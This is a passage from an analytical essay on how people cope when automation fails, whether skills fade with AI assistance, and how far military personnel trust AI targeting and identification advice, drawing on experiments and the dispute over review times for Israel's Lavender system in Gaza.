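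The crews tested the plant's pressure relief system using either manual procedures or a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. During the tests, a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse than those with less, and scored better on situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

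In their 2020 reply, Wickens and colleagues objected that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve stuck, but the procedure system kept working, and a working aid for managing faults might well improve people's response to a stuck valve. The objection is decisive if the question is how people cope with losing the aid. The experiment resembles an air-defence crew whose launcher jams while the classifier still marks targets correctly. The result is reassuring about that crew, but it can't show what the crew would do without the classifier.

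Wickens and colleagues had four more complaints:

- The awareness test asked operators how important each plant reading was, which a well-trained operator could answer without knowing whether a particular valve was open.
- The operators' own ratings did show more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and Jamieson and Skraaning gave them little weight.
- With eight crews in each test order, the study may have been too small to detect a real difference.
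- It had no measure of routine performance, so nobody could compare the gain in normal operation with the loss in failure.

Experienced operators know when they are losing track of a process, so their ratings deserve some weight, but ratings can't replace a test in which the aid fails. These objections don't show that the effect occurs in professional crews, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open. In one of the 18 experiments, Calhoun and colleagues had Air Force personnel plan routes for drones, a task that was new to them. More automation made their routine performance worse and left their situation awareness unchanged, so the benefit of automation isn't guaranteed either.

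### What counts as a failure?

The stuck valve led to a wider argument about how to define automation failure, which Skraaning and Jamieson took up again in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that a definition that is too narrow or too broad makes models of human performance less useful, and they describe three aviation safety events that don't fit the narrow definition. They also propose sorting failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, partly to help trainers write scenarios.

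Slides from a lecture at the US National Academies list hardware faults, software faults, and cases in which the automation does something the human didn't expect. In those last cases, the automation may be working properly, because the human may have misunderstood what it is doing. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should mainly specify how a system shows its state and behaviour, including when it works as designed and an accident still follows.

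Suppose a classifier marks any fast aircraft without a transponder reply as hostile, and the crew using the classifier don't know about this rule. An airliner's transponder then breaks. The software is working as designed, so a self-test would find no fault, and the crew would have no reason to switch to the fallback.

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, widens the idea further by placing failures within a system of several people and machines, where the response may depend on more than one operator. Van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, offer a complementary classification based on whether people are relying on practised skill, known rules or deeper knowledge. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, sees limits in the whole concept as the system's boundaries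 expand, and favours keeping several definitions.

The narrow definition is useful to a force planning for the loss of its AI because it specifies a test, which is to switch the aid off or corrupt its output and measure what the crew does. A crew that passes could still misunderstand the automation's behaviour, as in the airliner example, so that problem needs a separate test.

In a more recent experiment, the aid itself failed. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 students control simulated air traffic for three half-hour sessions. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether they would come too close. For the other half, the automation moved one of the aircraft by itself. Both versions missed the same six of 30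 conflicts and gave no sign of it.

Students with the more automated version took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve the missed conflicts, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how many they resolved. Those with the less automated version raised more false alarms about aircraft that would have passed safely.

The 12.1 seconds include the time students took to notice the failure. Students whose automation acted by itself had no reason to examine a pair of aircraft until they suspected it had missed a conflict, while the others were judging pairs all the time. The result supports the lumberjack effect for silent failures, but it doesn't show whether the students whose automation acted by itself were also slower to work out what to do. The automation kept handling the other conflicts, so they never had to take over the whole job.

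Griffiths and colleagues also asked the students about their workload, fatigue and trust every three minutes. When students rated their workload one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, they were 1.75 times less likely to resolve the next missed conflict. They resolved more of these conflicts when their trust was higher than usual, but in the team's previous study, higher trust than usual was associated with slower responses. A commander therefore has reason to worry about an overloaded crew, but not to use the crew's trust ratings to predict how it will cope.

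None of these experiments used a present-day AI model. The experimenters had trained the students to do the task by hand, and the screen showed the readings they needed. An AI classifier may distinguish drones from birds by patterns in the radar data that no operator can see. When it stops, the operator has to use a cruder method with different information, which is probably harder than any takeover in these studies.

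### A break-even calculation

Whether to accept a worse takeover in return for better routine performance depends on how often the system fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force can choose between two systems. The more automated one succeeds in 90% of missions when healthy and 30% when it has failed. The less automated one succeeds in 80% and 50%. If failures affect a share *p* of missions, the success rates in per cent are:

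More automated: 90 − 60*p*

Less automated: 80 − 30*p*

The two are equal when *p* is one third.

| Missions affected by failure | More automated | Less automated |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 88.8% | 79.4% |
| 20% | 78% | 74% |
| 33.3% | 70% | 70% |
| 50% | 60% | 65% |

The more automated system performs 10 percentage points better than the less automated one when it works and 20 points worse when it fails, so it is better overall only if it fails in less than a third of missions (10 ÷ 30). It would do much better overall in peacetime trials with failures in 2% of missions, but worse against an enemy who could jam or deceive it in half of all missions.

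The enemy may not need to go that far. If he disrupts only one mission in five, but chooses missions that matter three times as much as the rest, those missions make up 43% of the total weighted by importance (0.6 of 1.4), and the less automated system is the better choice. The calculation also assumes that the two systems fail equally often. If the more automated system depends on extra data links and fails twice as often, it loses its advantage once the less automated one fails in one mission in nine.

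Better preparation raises the failure rate at which the two systems break even. If practice increased the more automated system's success rate after a failure from 30% to 40%, it would remain the better choice until failures affected half of all missions.

A force can't take these success rates from the published experiments, because tau gives only the order of the conditions. It would have to measure them with its own crews, by making the systems fail during trials. The crews should have used the automation for months beforehand, since people fresh from manual training may still have skills they would later lose.

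## Do skills fade when a machine does the work?

The students in the space-capsule experiment lost their aid only hours after learning to work without it, too soon to have forgotten much. A battery may rely on its classifier for years before the classifier fails. If an operator then sorts aircraft badly by hand, he may never have learned how, he may have lost the skill through lack of practice, or he may still have the skill but not be paying enough attention. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) also separates the erosion of expertise from "upskilling inhibition", in which people never get the chance to acquire it.

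Each problem needs its own remedy. A recruit who has only ever worked with the classifier needs teaching from the beginning, because he has no earlier skill to refresh. An operator who has lost the skill needs regular practice. Neither remedy helps much when someone's attention has drifted, since he already knows what to do. He needs fewer competing tasks, or an active part in the work while the classifier is running.

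A commander could tell these cases apart by switching the classifier off twice, once with a warning and once without. An operator who does well when warned but badly when surprised probably still has the skill but struggles with attention or with rebuilding his picture of the situation. One who does badly both times lacks the skill, and his training record should show whether he ever had it.

### Airline pilots

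Forgetting is easiest to study in people who stop work altogether. In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. Pilots who had learned thoroughly could still read the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as recalling procedures, keeping track of the remaining steps, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising that something was abnormal.

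Airline pilots keep flying, but automation does much of the work. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots from US airlines in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, about three quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and works out the next step of the route.

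The pilots had mostly kept their skill at controlling the aircraft by hand. With the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to steer) both off, they missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds on arrival, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant, even though only two of the 16 pilots said they practised this way at least sometimes. They had more trouble when they had to break off a landing and climb away, missing 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two hand-flown conditions.

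The pilots did much worse at the thinking part of flying. Casner and colleagues took away the flight management computer and asked them to navigate by radio beacons, which none of them practised at work. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But three descended below the minimum altitude, seven misjudged the point for breaking off the landing by two nautical miles or more, and six did not fly the published heading afterwards. Four read an altitude from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without such an error.

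The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, and then made instruments fail. The pilots were much better at noticing a failure than at working out what to do about it. All 16 noticed that something was wrong with the altimeter, but five did not check it against the other altimeters in the cockpit, and all five strayed from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until they set off the stall warning, and half of the pilots set it off four times or more.

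It is harder to say whether their thinking skills had faded, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier and there was no comparison group that had kept practising. All 16 said they had trained thoroughly in beacon navigation, so they had probably learned it once. Inattention is a more serious alternative explanation. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. They were thinking about something other than the flight 20% of the time on autopilot, but only 7% of the time when they flew with neither autopilot nor flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30% of the variation in errors between pilots.

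Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following the flight while the computer navigates lose the skill through disuse. But a pilot whose mind wandered during the test could have made the same errors with his skill intact, and 16 pilots are too few to show which explanation is right. The pilots retained their hand control well, but under either explanation this offers an air-defence operator little reassurance, because sorting objects on a screen is nearly all thinking.

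### Doctors looking for polyps

The best-known evidence from real work with modern AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and doctors judge the quality of the search by the share of examinations that find at least one, known as the adenoma detection rate.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after it was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points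 (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience, so they had learned the skill. Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause of the fall, because they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If the AI did cause the fall, it more likely did so by reducing their attention or effort. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who over-rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. If so, "deskilling" is a misleading name for the problem, and more unaided practice is not the obvious cure, since these doctors were already getting plenty.

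The AI may not have caused the fall. The study compared results before and after AI was introduced, but had no comparison group of centres that worked without AI over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each search took. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which often happens by chance after an unusually good period.

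The patients also differed between the two periods, though age explains little of the fall in detection. The doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. Age alone would have lowered the overall rate by six points only if the share of older patients had dropped by about 29 points (6 ÷ 0.208), but the median age fell only from 62 to 59. The second period also had more men, which should have raised the rate. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. They could not adjust for unrecorded differences, and in more than a third of cases they did not know why the patient had come.

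The examinations *with* AI are a reason for doubt. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the 28.4% they found before they had any AI. The rate for all examinations in the second period was 24.0%. Perhaps the doctors had become so much less careful that even the AI could not make up for it. But the rates with and without AI would also both have fallen if the new patients had fewer adenomas.

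Scientific American reported that reliance on AI degrades physicians' abilities. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss after AI is removed in only one study, the one discussed here. The review lists seasonal variation and longer-term trends as other possible explanations for that study's result. However, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's results "a reassuring signal". Budzyń and colleagues call for a randomised crossover trial, which would be a much better test than another before-and-after comparison.

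### Experiments that take the assistant away

Chatbots are easier to study in this way, because an experimenter can assign people to work with or without one and then test everybody without it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three such experiments with 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and some people had a chatbot that already had the answers. The experimenters then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. People who had used the chatbot solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

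The researchers point out a flaw in that experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with the chatbot could pass by copying its answers. This removed 43 of the 163 people working alone and only 6 of the 191 with the chatbot, which left the comparison group stronger. In the second experiment they screened everyone beforehand. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6 (71% against 77%), and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. The third experiment, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76% against 89%), and those who had used the chatbot skipped more.

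Fifteen minutes is too short for adults to forget fractions. The people who worked alone had had more practice, and some of the others seem to have lost patience. The drop was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked the chatbot for answers. In the second experiment, they solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had worked alone. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so part of the difference may come from existing differences between the groups. They also had little reason to persist because their pay did not depend on the answers, whereas a crew under attack would be very unlikely to skip a drone because it looked difficult.

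Other experiments mostly test whether people learn something new while an AI helps them, so they are evidence about skills people never learned, not skills they lost. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews trials by Bastani and colleagues; Shen and Tamkin; Barcaui; Contractor and Reyes; and a separate team also led by a Fan. The trials differ widely in how participants performed without the AI.

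| Trial | People | What they did with AI | Later result without it, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues (2025) | About 1,000 school students | Practised mathematics | 17% lower exam scores; no detectable loss with a version that gave hints |
| Shen and Tamkin (2026) | Professional software engineers | Learned a new programming library | 17% lower quiz scores |
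| Barcaui (2025) | 120 undergraduates | Studied with a chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
| Fan and colleagues (2025) | 117 people | Wrote essays | No detectable difference in knowledge gained |
| Contractor and Reyes (2026) | 211 people | Studied with an assistant | 0.27 standard deviations higher |

The gain in the last row would lift an average student above about 61% of the people who had no AI, and most of it remained a week later. People who had asked the assistant to explain concepts got most of the gain. Those who had the assistant write text for them lost their gains once they could no longer use it.

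The largest of these experiments found no harm either. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to diagnose a business problem and write a reply to their boss, with or without an AI assistant. Straight afterwards, everyone answered questions without it. Among people with less education, those who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations. Among people with more education, the two groups did about the same. The questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so the experiment shows that people had taken in the work they did with the AI, but not that they could have handled a new problem alone.

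Fan argues that whether skills fade may depend on who does the thinking, a strong candidate explanation that Fan says is not yet established. The school mathematics trial fits this explanation well, because Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned students to the version that gave answers or the one that gave hints. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) similarly reports that, with logic puzzles, people's skill development was more closely associated with how much independent reasoning they did while they had the AI than with how often they asked it for help. But making learners do more for themselves can go too far. In a semester-long trial that Fan describes, Alsaiari and colleagues found that students who received only prompts to reflect often failed to act on them.

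All of these trials were short compared with a military career. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming practice site from 2018 to 2025. Signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth among most users, but not among those who had reached the main international contests, where AI is banned. The paper's explanation is that the contests select people who use AI to support their practice rather than replace it. It also notes that two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in the skill they have acquired. A commander who only sees operators working with the classifier could likewise fail to notice which of them have learned the job.

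### Finding the way without satellites

Commanders often warn troops that relying on GPS, the American satellite navigation system, could be disastrous when an enemy jams it. Seck (2026), in *Is GPS reliance making troops less observant?*, reported on 29 June that a planned study will examine whether this reliance also makes them less observant. Steven Weisberg and Hunter Ball, psychologists at the University of Texas at Arlington, will use virtual reality to compare what people observe and recall with and without navigation aids. The Department of Defense is funding the study through a $200,000 sub-grant. The study is due to last a year and was still "upcoming" in the report, so results are unlikely before the middle of 2027.

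Comparing people who use an aid with people who don't will mainly show what the users fail to take in while using it. To find out whether years of satellite navigation weaken the ability to navigate, researchers would have to test the same people over a long period. Ball also wants to study how people differ, since someone with low cognitive ability might always rely on the aid and benefit from it.

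The 747 pilots' performance is useful evidence here too, because they had lost a moving map. They could still use the radio beacons but often lost track of where they were on the route and what came next. They had at least trained to navigate without the map. A soldier who has followed a phone since childhood may have no such training, and would need a navigation course before a refresher could help.

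### How much practice is enough?

Researchers know more about which skills need practice than about how often they need it. From the 1971 results, Mengelkoch and colleagues advised pilots to learn hand-eye skills well and then practise them occasionally, but to practise thinking skills more often, however well they had learned them. American flying rules follow the same pattern. According to Casner and colleagues, a pilot can go almost two years without flying and still fly alone when conditions let him navigate by sight, but only six months if he wants to fly on instruments.

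Those limits do not measure how fast skill fades. The 1971 experiment tested pilots after a single gap of four months, so it showed that their thinking skills had declined by then, but not when the decline began. Some complex skills also last longer. A 2011 study by Boet and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues cite, reported that people retained complex procedural skills for at least a year after one session in a realistic simulator.

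What people practise also matters. Seven of the 16 airline pilots said their regular training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings, yet they handled the failures no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training repeats a few familiar failures. They also doubt that steering by hand with the flight director on keeps a pilot's instrument reading sharp, because the flight director already calculates how to steer. An operator who sorts aircraft "by hand" with the classifier's marks still on the screen would have the same problem. Casner and colleagues see good evidence that computer-based simulators can train thinking skills effectively, which would make frequent practice much cheaper.

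A force could measure how often its own crews need to practise without the classifier. It would train them all to the same standard without it, return them to normal work with it, and test a different group after one, two, four and eight months. Each group should take the test only once, because the test is also practice. Suppose, with invented figures, that crews identify 90% of objects correctly just after training, 86% after one month, 78% after two and 60% after four. If the battery needs at least 75%, its crews should practise about every two months.

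## Do soldiers trust AI advice too much or too little?

An operator who has kept up his skill at identifying aircraft still has to decide when to trust his own judgment over the machine's advice. Most of the evidence on that decision has come from students, pilots, doctors and programmers. A few experiments have tested military decisions, and most of those experiments used military personnel. The results showed less blind deference than critics of military AI expect, although reports from the war in Gaza describe officers approving a machine's suggestions in seconds.

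### Nine thousand civilians identify aircraft

The largest of these experiments used civilians. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and said whether each belonged to their own country's forces or to an enemy. After five practice pictures with feedback, they identified ten more, with some of the aircraft's features hidden and either 10 or 7 seconds for each picture.

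An adviser then usually gave an opinion, and the person could keep the first answer or switch. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Combining these three variables made eight versions. In a ninth, the person received no advice and the first answer stood.

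People switched answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. There were two possible answers and the advice was right at random, so it would have contradicted them only about half the time. If they seldom switched when the advice agreed with them, they switched in nearly half of the rounds when it disagreed.

Horowitz and Kahn examined how this depended on a person's background in AI, which they scored from questions about knowledge, familiarity and experience. They estimated that people with the lowest score switched 20% of the time after advice from an AI. The rate peaked at 25% for people with middling scores and fell to 16% for those with the highest. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate what they know. On this account, people with no background in AI are wary of it, people with some background expect too much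 of it, and people with a lot know when to question it.

The right-hand side of the curve is based on few people. Three quarters of the sample scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Because the advice was often right, switching was not necessarily a mistake. The curve shows how often people deferred to the AI, but not whether they deferred at the right times. Horowitz and Kahn have a more useful result on that question. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, instead of introducing one, rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

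People who were better at the task also switched their answers less often after AI advice. Those who got every practice picture right switched 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right. But most of the sample had very little skill. The average score was 2.65 out of five, when guessing would have given 2.5. Someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice, so these results are weak evidence of how readily a trained operator would defer to an AI.

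### West Point cadets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets did the same task. The main comparison used only the easier rounds with AI advice, where a careful person could work out the answer from the picture.

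| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following the AI when it was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row comes from a regression, a statistical model that adjusted for age, sex, practice score, AI background and trust in AI. Its figures are about twice those in the second row, mainly because the regression left out rounds in which the AI was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 3.9% in the second row is a share of all the rounds counted, including those. A commander would want the higher figure because it estimates how often a cadet follows the AI when it is wrong. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

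The third row is much harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice. But the advice was right in about half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or roughly 258, so 229 rejections would mean the cadets turned down correct advice 89% of the time, which is hard to believe of people who seemed open to AI. A more likely explanation is that the count includes rounds in which the cadet's first answer was already right, so there was nothing to change.

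If the cadets' first answers in these rounds were right 77% of the time, as they were in practice, they would already have been right in about 199 of the 258 rounds. The advice could have corrected them in the other 59, and they would have stuck to their mistake in about 30 of those. Rejecting half of the useful corrections would still be a real problem, but this is a rough estimate. Kahn and colleagues warn that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

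It is also unclear why the cadets followed bad advice less often than the public did. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI helped, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The training was not assigned at random, and West Point selects its students. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI was much more familiar. The public sample came from nine countries and the cadets from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

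The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of the practice pictures right against 52% for the public. The regression adjusted for this, but five pictures are a crude measure of skill. In the same regression, neither AI background nor trust in AI predicted who would follow bad advice. That fits poorly with the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets, and with the curve in the earlier study.

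The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues see this as well-judged trust, and the cadets used the information they had sensibly. In the experiment, however, chance decided whether the advice was right, so the "tested" adviser was no more reliable than the other one. A real crew could make the same mistake by trusting a classifier that passed its tests before the enemy found a way to fool it.

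The experiment couldn't measure omission errors at all, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross used a more realistic system in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution in July. They built a replica of a decision-support system that armed forces use for targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property).

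*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky and his colleagues found no sign of automation bias, though he stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

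This experiment is the most relevant in one respect, because its participants were military personnel judging strikes through a realistic screen. But it compares two sources of advice, and an operator who trusts software less than a colleague can still trust it too much. Suppose, with invented figures, that officers approve 90% of strikes recommended by an analyst and 80% of those recommended by software. By this measure they are averse to the software, but if they can't tell its good recommendations from its bad ones, they will still approve 80% of the bad ones.

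A lower approval rate isn't always a sign of aversion, either. An officer who asks for more information before approving a strike that would kill many civilians may just be doing his job. The disappearance of the gap is also ambiguous. The extra detail may have helped people judge the recommendations, as the abstract suggests, or it may only have made the software seem more convincing. To tell which, an experimenter would need to count the wrong recommendations that people approved with and without the extra detail.

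A person's state of mind may matter as much as the source of the advice. A reader who summarized the paper beneath Schneier's post wrote that participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes, as did men and political conservatives.

### Australian cadets at a remote gun

An Australian team recorded whether people fired, if only by clicking a mouse, rather than surveying them about what they would do. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues had 81 trainee officers play the gunner of a remotely controlled weapon protecting a patrol. Each trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared near the patrol. The trainee moved a crosshair over the scene and either clicked to shoot or let the clip run out.

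The stranger might carry a rifle, a camera or a phone, and might wear civilian or military clothes. Some clips had labels like those of Athena AI, a product that draws boxes around objects on a screen and names them. Only some of these labels were correct, and the other clips had none. The trainees' orders allowed them to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent, so each clip had a correct decision.

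The labels made no detectable difference, whether they were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees gave the labels little weight because they were confident in what they saw. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, a longer report on the project by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, limits the finding to fairly simple situations in which people trust their own eyes.

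Another, more mundane reason may be that the labels named objects, while the decision depended on intent. The trainees knew that civilians in the area carried weapons, so even a correct label reading "rifle" would not have told them whether to fire. With 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a small effect, which would still matter because a mistake could mean shooting a person holding a camera.

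Together with the aircraft experiments, the Australian result suggests that people rely on an AI when they have little evidence of their own. The civilians who could barely tell one aircraft from another often deferred to the AI, the cadets did so less often, and the Australians, who could see the rifle or the phone, hardly ever did. The experiments differ in too many other ways for this to be more than a plausible pattern. If it holds, an air-defence operator is at risk of relying too much on AI, because he usually sees only a symbol on a screen, not the aircraft.

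### The dispute over review times in Gaza

Reporting from Gaza, by contrast, suggests too much trust. In April 2024 +972 Magazine reported on Lavender, an Israeli system that listed suspected militants. Responsible Statecraft's *Israel using secret AI tech to target Palestinians* summarises allegations that the military used the system to select over 30,000 targets with minimal human input, and that personnel ignored its 10% false positive rate. *Black Box Warfare*, in a passage quoted by another reader beneath Schneier's post, puts the number of targets at more than 37,000 and mentions reports that many operators approved suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. If 10% of the listings were wrong, a list that long would wrongly include about 3,700 people.

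Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post investigation, judge that the early reports of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were "likely incorrect". They think Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

The film *NAZA*, named after the Israeli military's acronym for collateral damage, revived the argument in September 2026. *‘NAZA’* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) presents the film as the testimony of people responsible for the killing of civilians. The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* reports the Israeli side's reply that trained air force and legal officers take part in targeting decisions. It also reports that the military acknowledges people make more mistakes when they have less time, as in a hostage rescue in June 2024. A military official told i24NEWS (*IDF*,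 2026) that targeting has seven stages, and that the people in the film had served only in the first and had no access to the rest.

Both accounts could be largely true. An officer in the first stage might spend 20 seconds confirming that a name belongs on a list, while lawyers and air force staff spend much longer on the strike that follows. The important question is then whether anyone in the later stages checks the identification again. A lawyer weighing expected civilian deaths against the target's value normally has to start by assuming who the target is. If everyone in the six later stages accepts the first officer's answer, the target's identity is checked only once, and briefly.

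Neither side's evidence settles this. The critics rely on testimony from participants who may have seen only part of the process. The military can see all of it but has an interest in defending it. Logs of how long reviewers spent on each target and how often they rejected one would be much better evidence than either.

The 2026 war with Iran has produced little evidence about how much soldiers trust AI. Kahn and colleagues cite reporting that Maven, the American targeting system, brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than hours or days, and that American forces struck thousands of targets in a short time. Common Dreams carried an allegation that Israel bombed a park in Iran because an AI had identified it as a government site and nobody had checked. The person making the allegation inferred this from the choice of target and offered no record of how Israel made that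 choice. Neither the reporting nor the allegation shows an operator deferring to an AI against his own judgement.

### How sceptical officers can approve almost everything

The surveys and the reports from Gaza need not conflict, because they describe decisions made under different conditions. A survey measures what people think of a recommendation when they have time to consider it, nobody is waiting for the answer, and refusing has no consequences. An officer in a war has a queue of targets to review, and if he rejects one, he may have to justify the refusal to a commander who wants more targets.

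Lack of time alone can leave AI advice unchecked. Suppose an officer needs five minutes to check a target properly, so he can check 96 in an eight-hour shift. If the system produces 50 targets a day, he can check them all. If it produces 500, he can check fewer than one in five, and his commander must decide whether the other 404 wait or go through unexamined. However much the officer distrusts the software, his distrust affects only which 96 he checks.

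At the reported 20 seconds a name, one officer could review the 37,000 names reportedly listed by Lavender in 26 eight-hour shifts. At ten minutes a name, the job would take 771 shifts. A force that wants the longer check needs about 30 times as many reviewers or a much shorter list.

Commanders and politicians can push for speed. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a strongly critical opinion article, recounts an exchange first published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. About two days into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the chief of staff replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, 35 days into the war.

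That is one target every three and a half minutes, day and night. The rate indicates the demand on reviewers, but not how long anyone spent on each target, since many teams can work at once. Ben Daniel argues that when people approve targets in seconds, we learn very little from their signatures.

Orders can also determine whether an officer approves a target before he sees it. The NZ Herald quotes Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the Israeli military, as saying that in 2014 the military accepted one civilian death for a high-level militant. The Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, citing soldiers' testimony, says the limit in the Gaza war was about 15 civilian deaths for a low-level militant. According to The Jerusalem Post, the military says such limits were never meant to produce automatic approval. Still, an officer who approves nearly everything below the limit may be following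 the rule as he understands it, in which case his approvals would not be evidence of how much he trusts the software.

Kahn and colleagues make this distinction in their conclusion. If standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the senior officers who wrote them, and the operator need not be biased. Training in scepticism might help a biased operator, but it would not help one who has 20 seconds and an order to keep working through the list. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, similarly treat speed as a separate threat to human oversight, alongside cognitive bias and system error.

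Shereshevsky considers the pace of target production a deeper risk than automation bias, though he notes that his argument is theoretical. In his example, a human-led process might find 100 legitimate targets in a year, while an AI system might find 50 in a day. The laws of war permit but do not require attacks on lawful targets, and armed forces have often held back partly because they lacked the capacity to strike them all. He leaves open whether forces in a bitter urban war would hold back much more without the software.

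### After months of correct answers

None of these experiments put people in the position of the air-defence operator on Saturday night, whose classifier had been right all week, let alone of a crew whose classifier has been right for months. In the two aircraft experiments, people had ten rounds with an adviser whose accuracy was a matter of chance. The Australians saw 12 clips with a mix of right, wrong and missing labels. The Israeli experiments varied the source and detail of the information, but not how long the system had worked well for its users.

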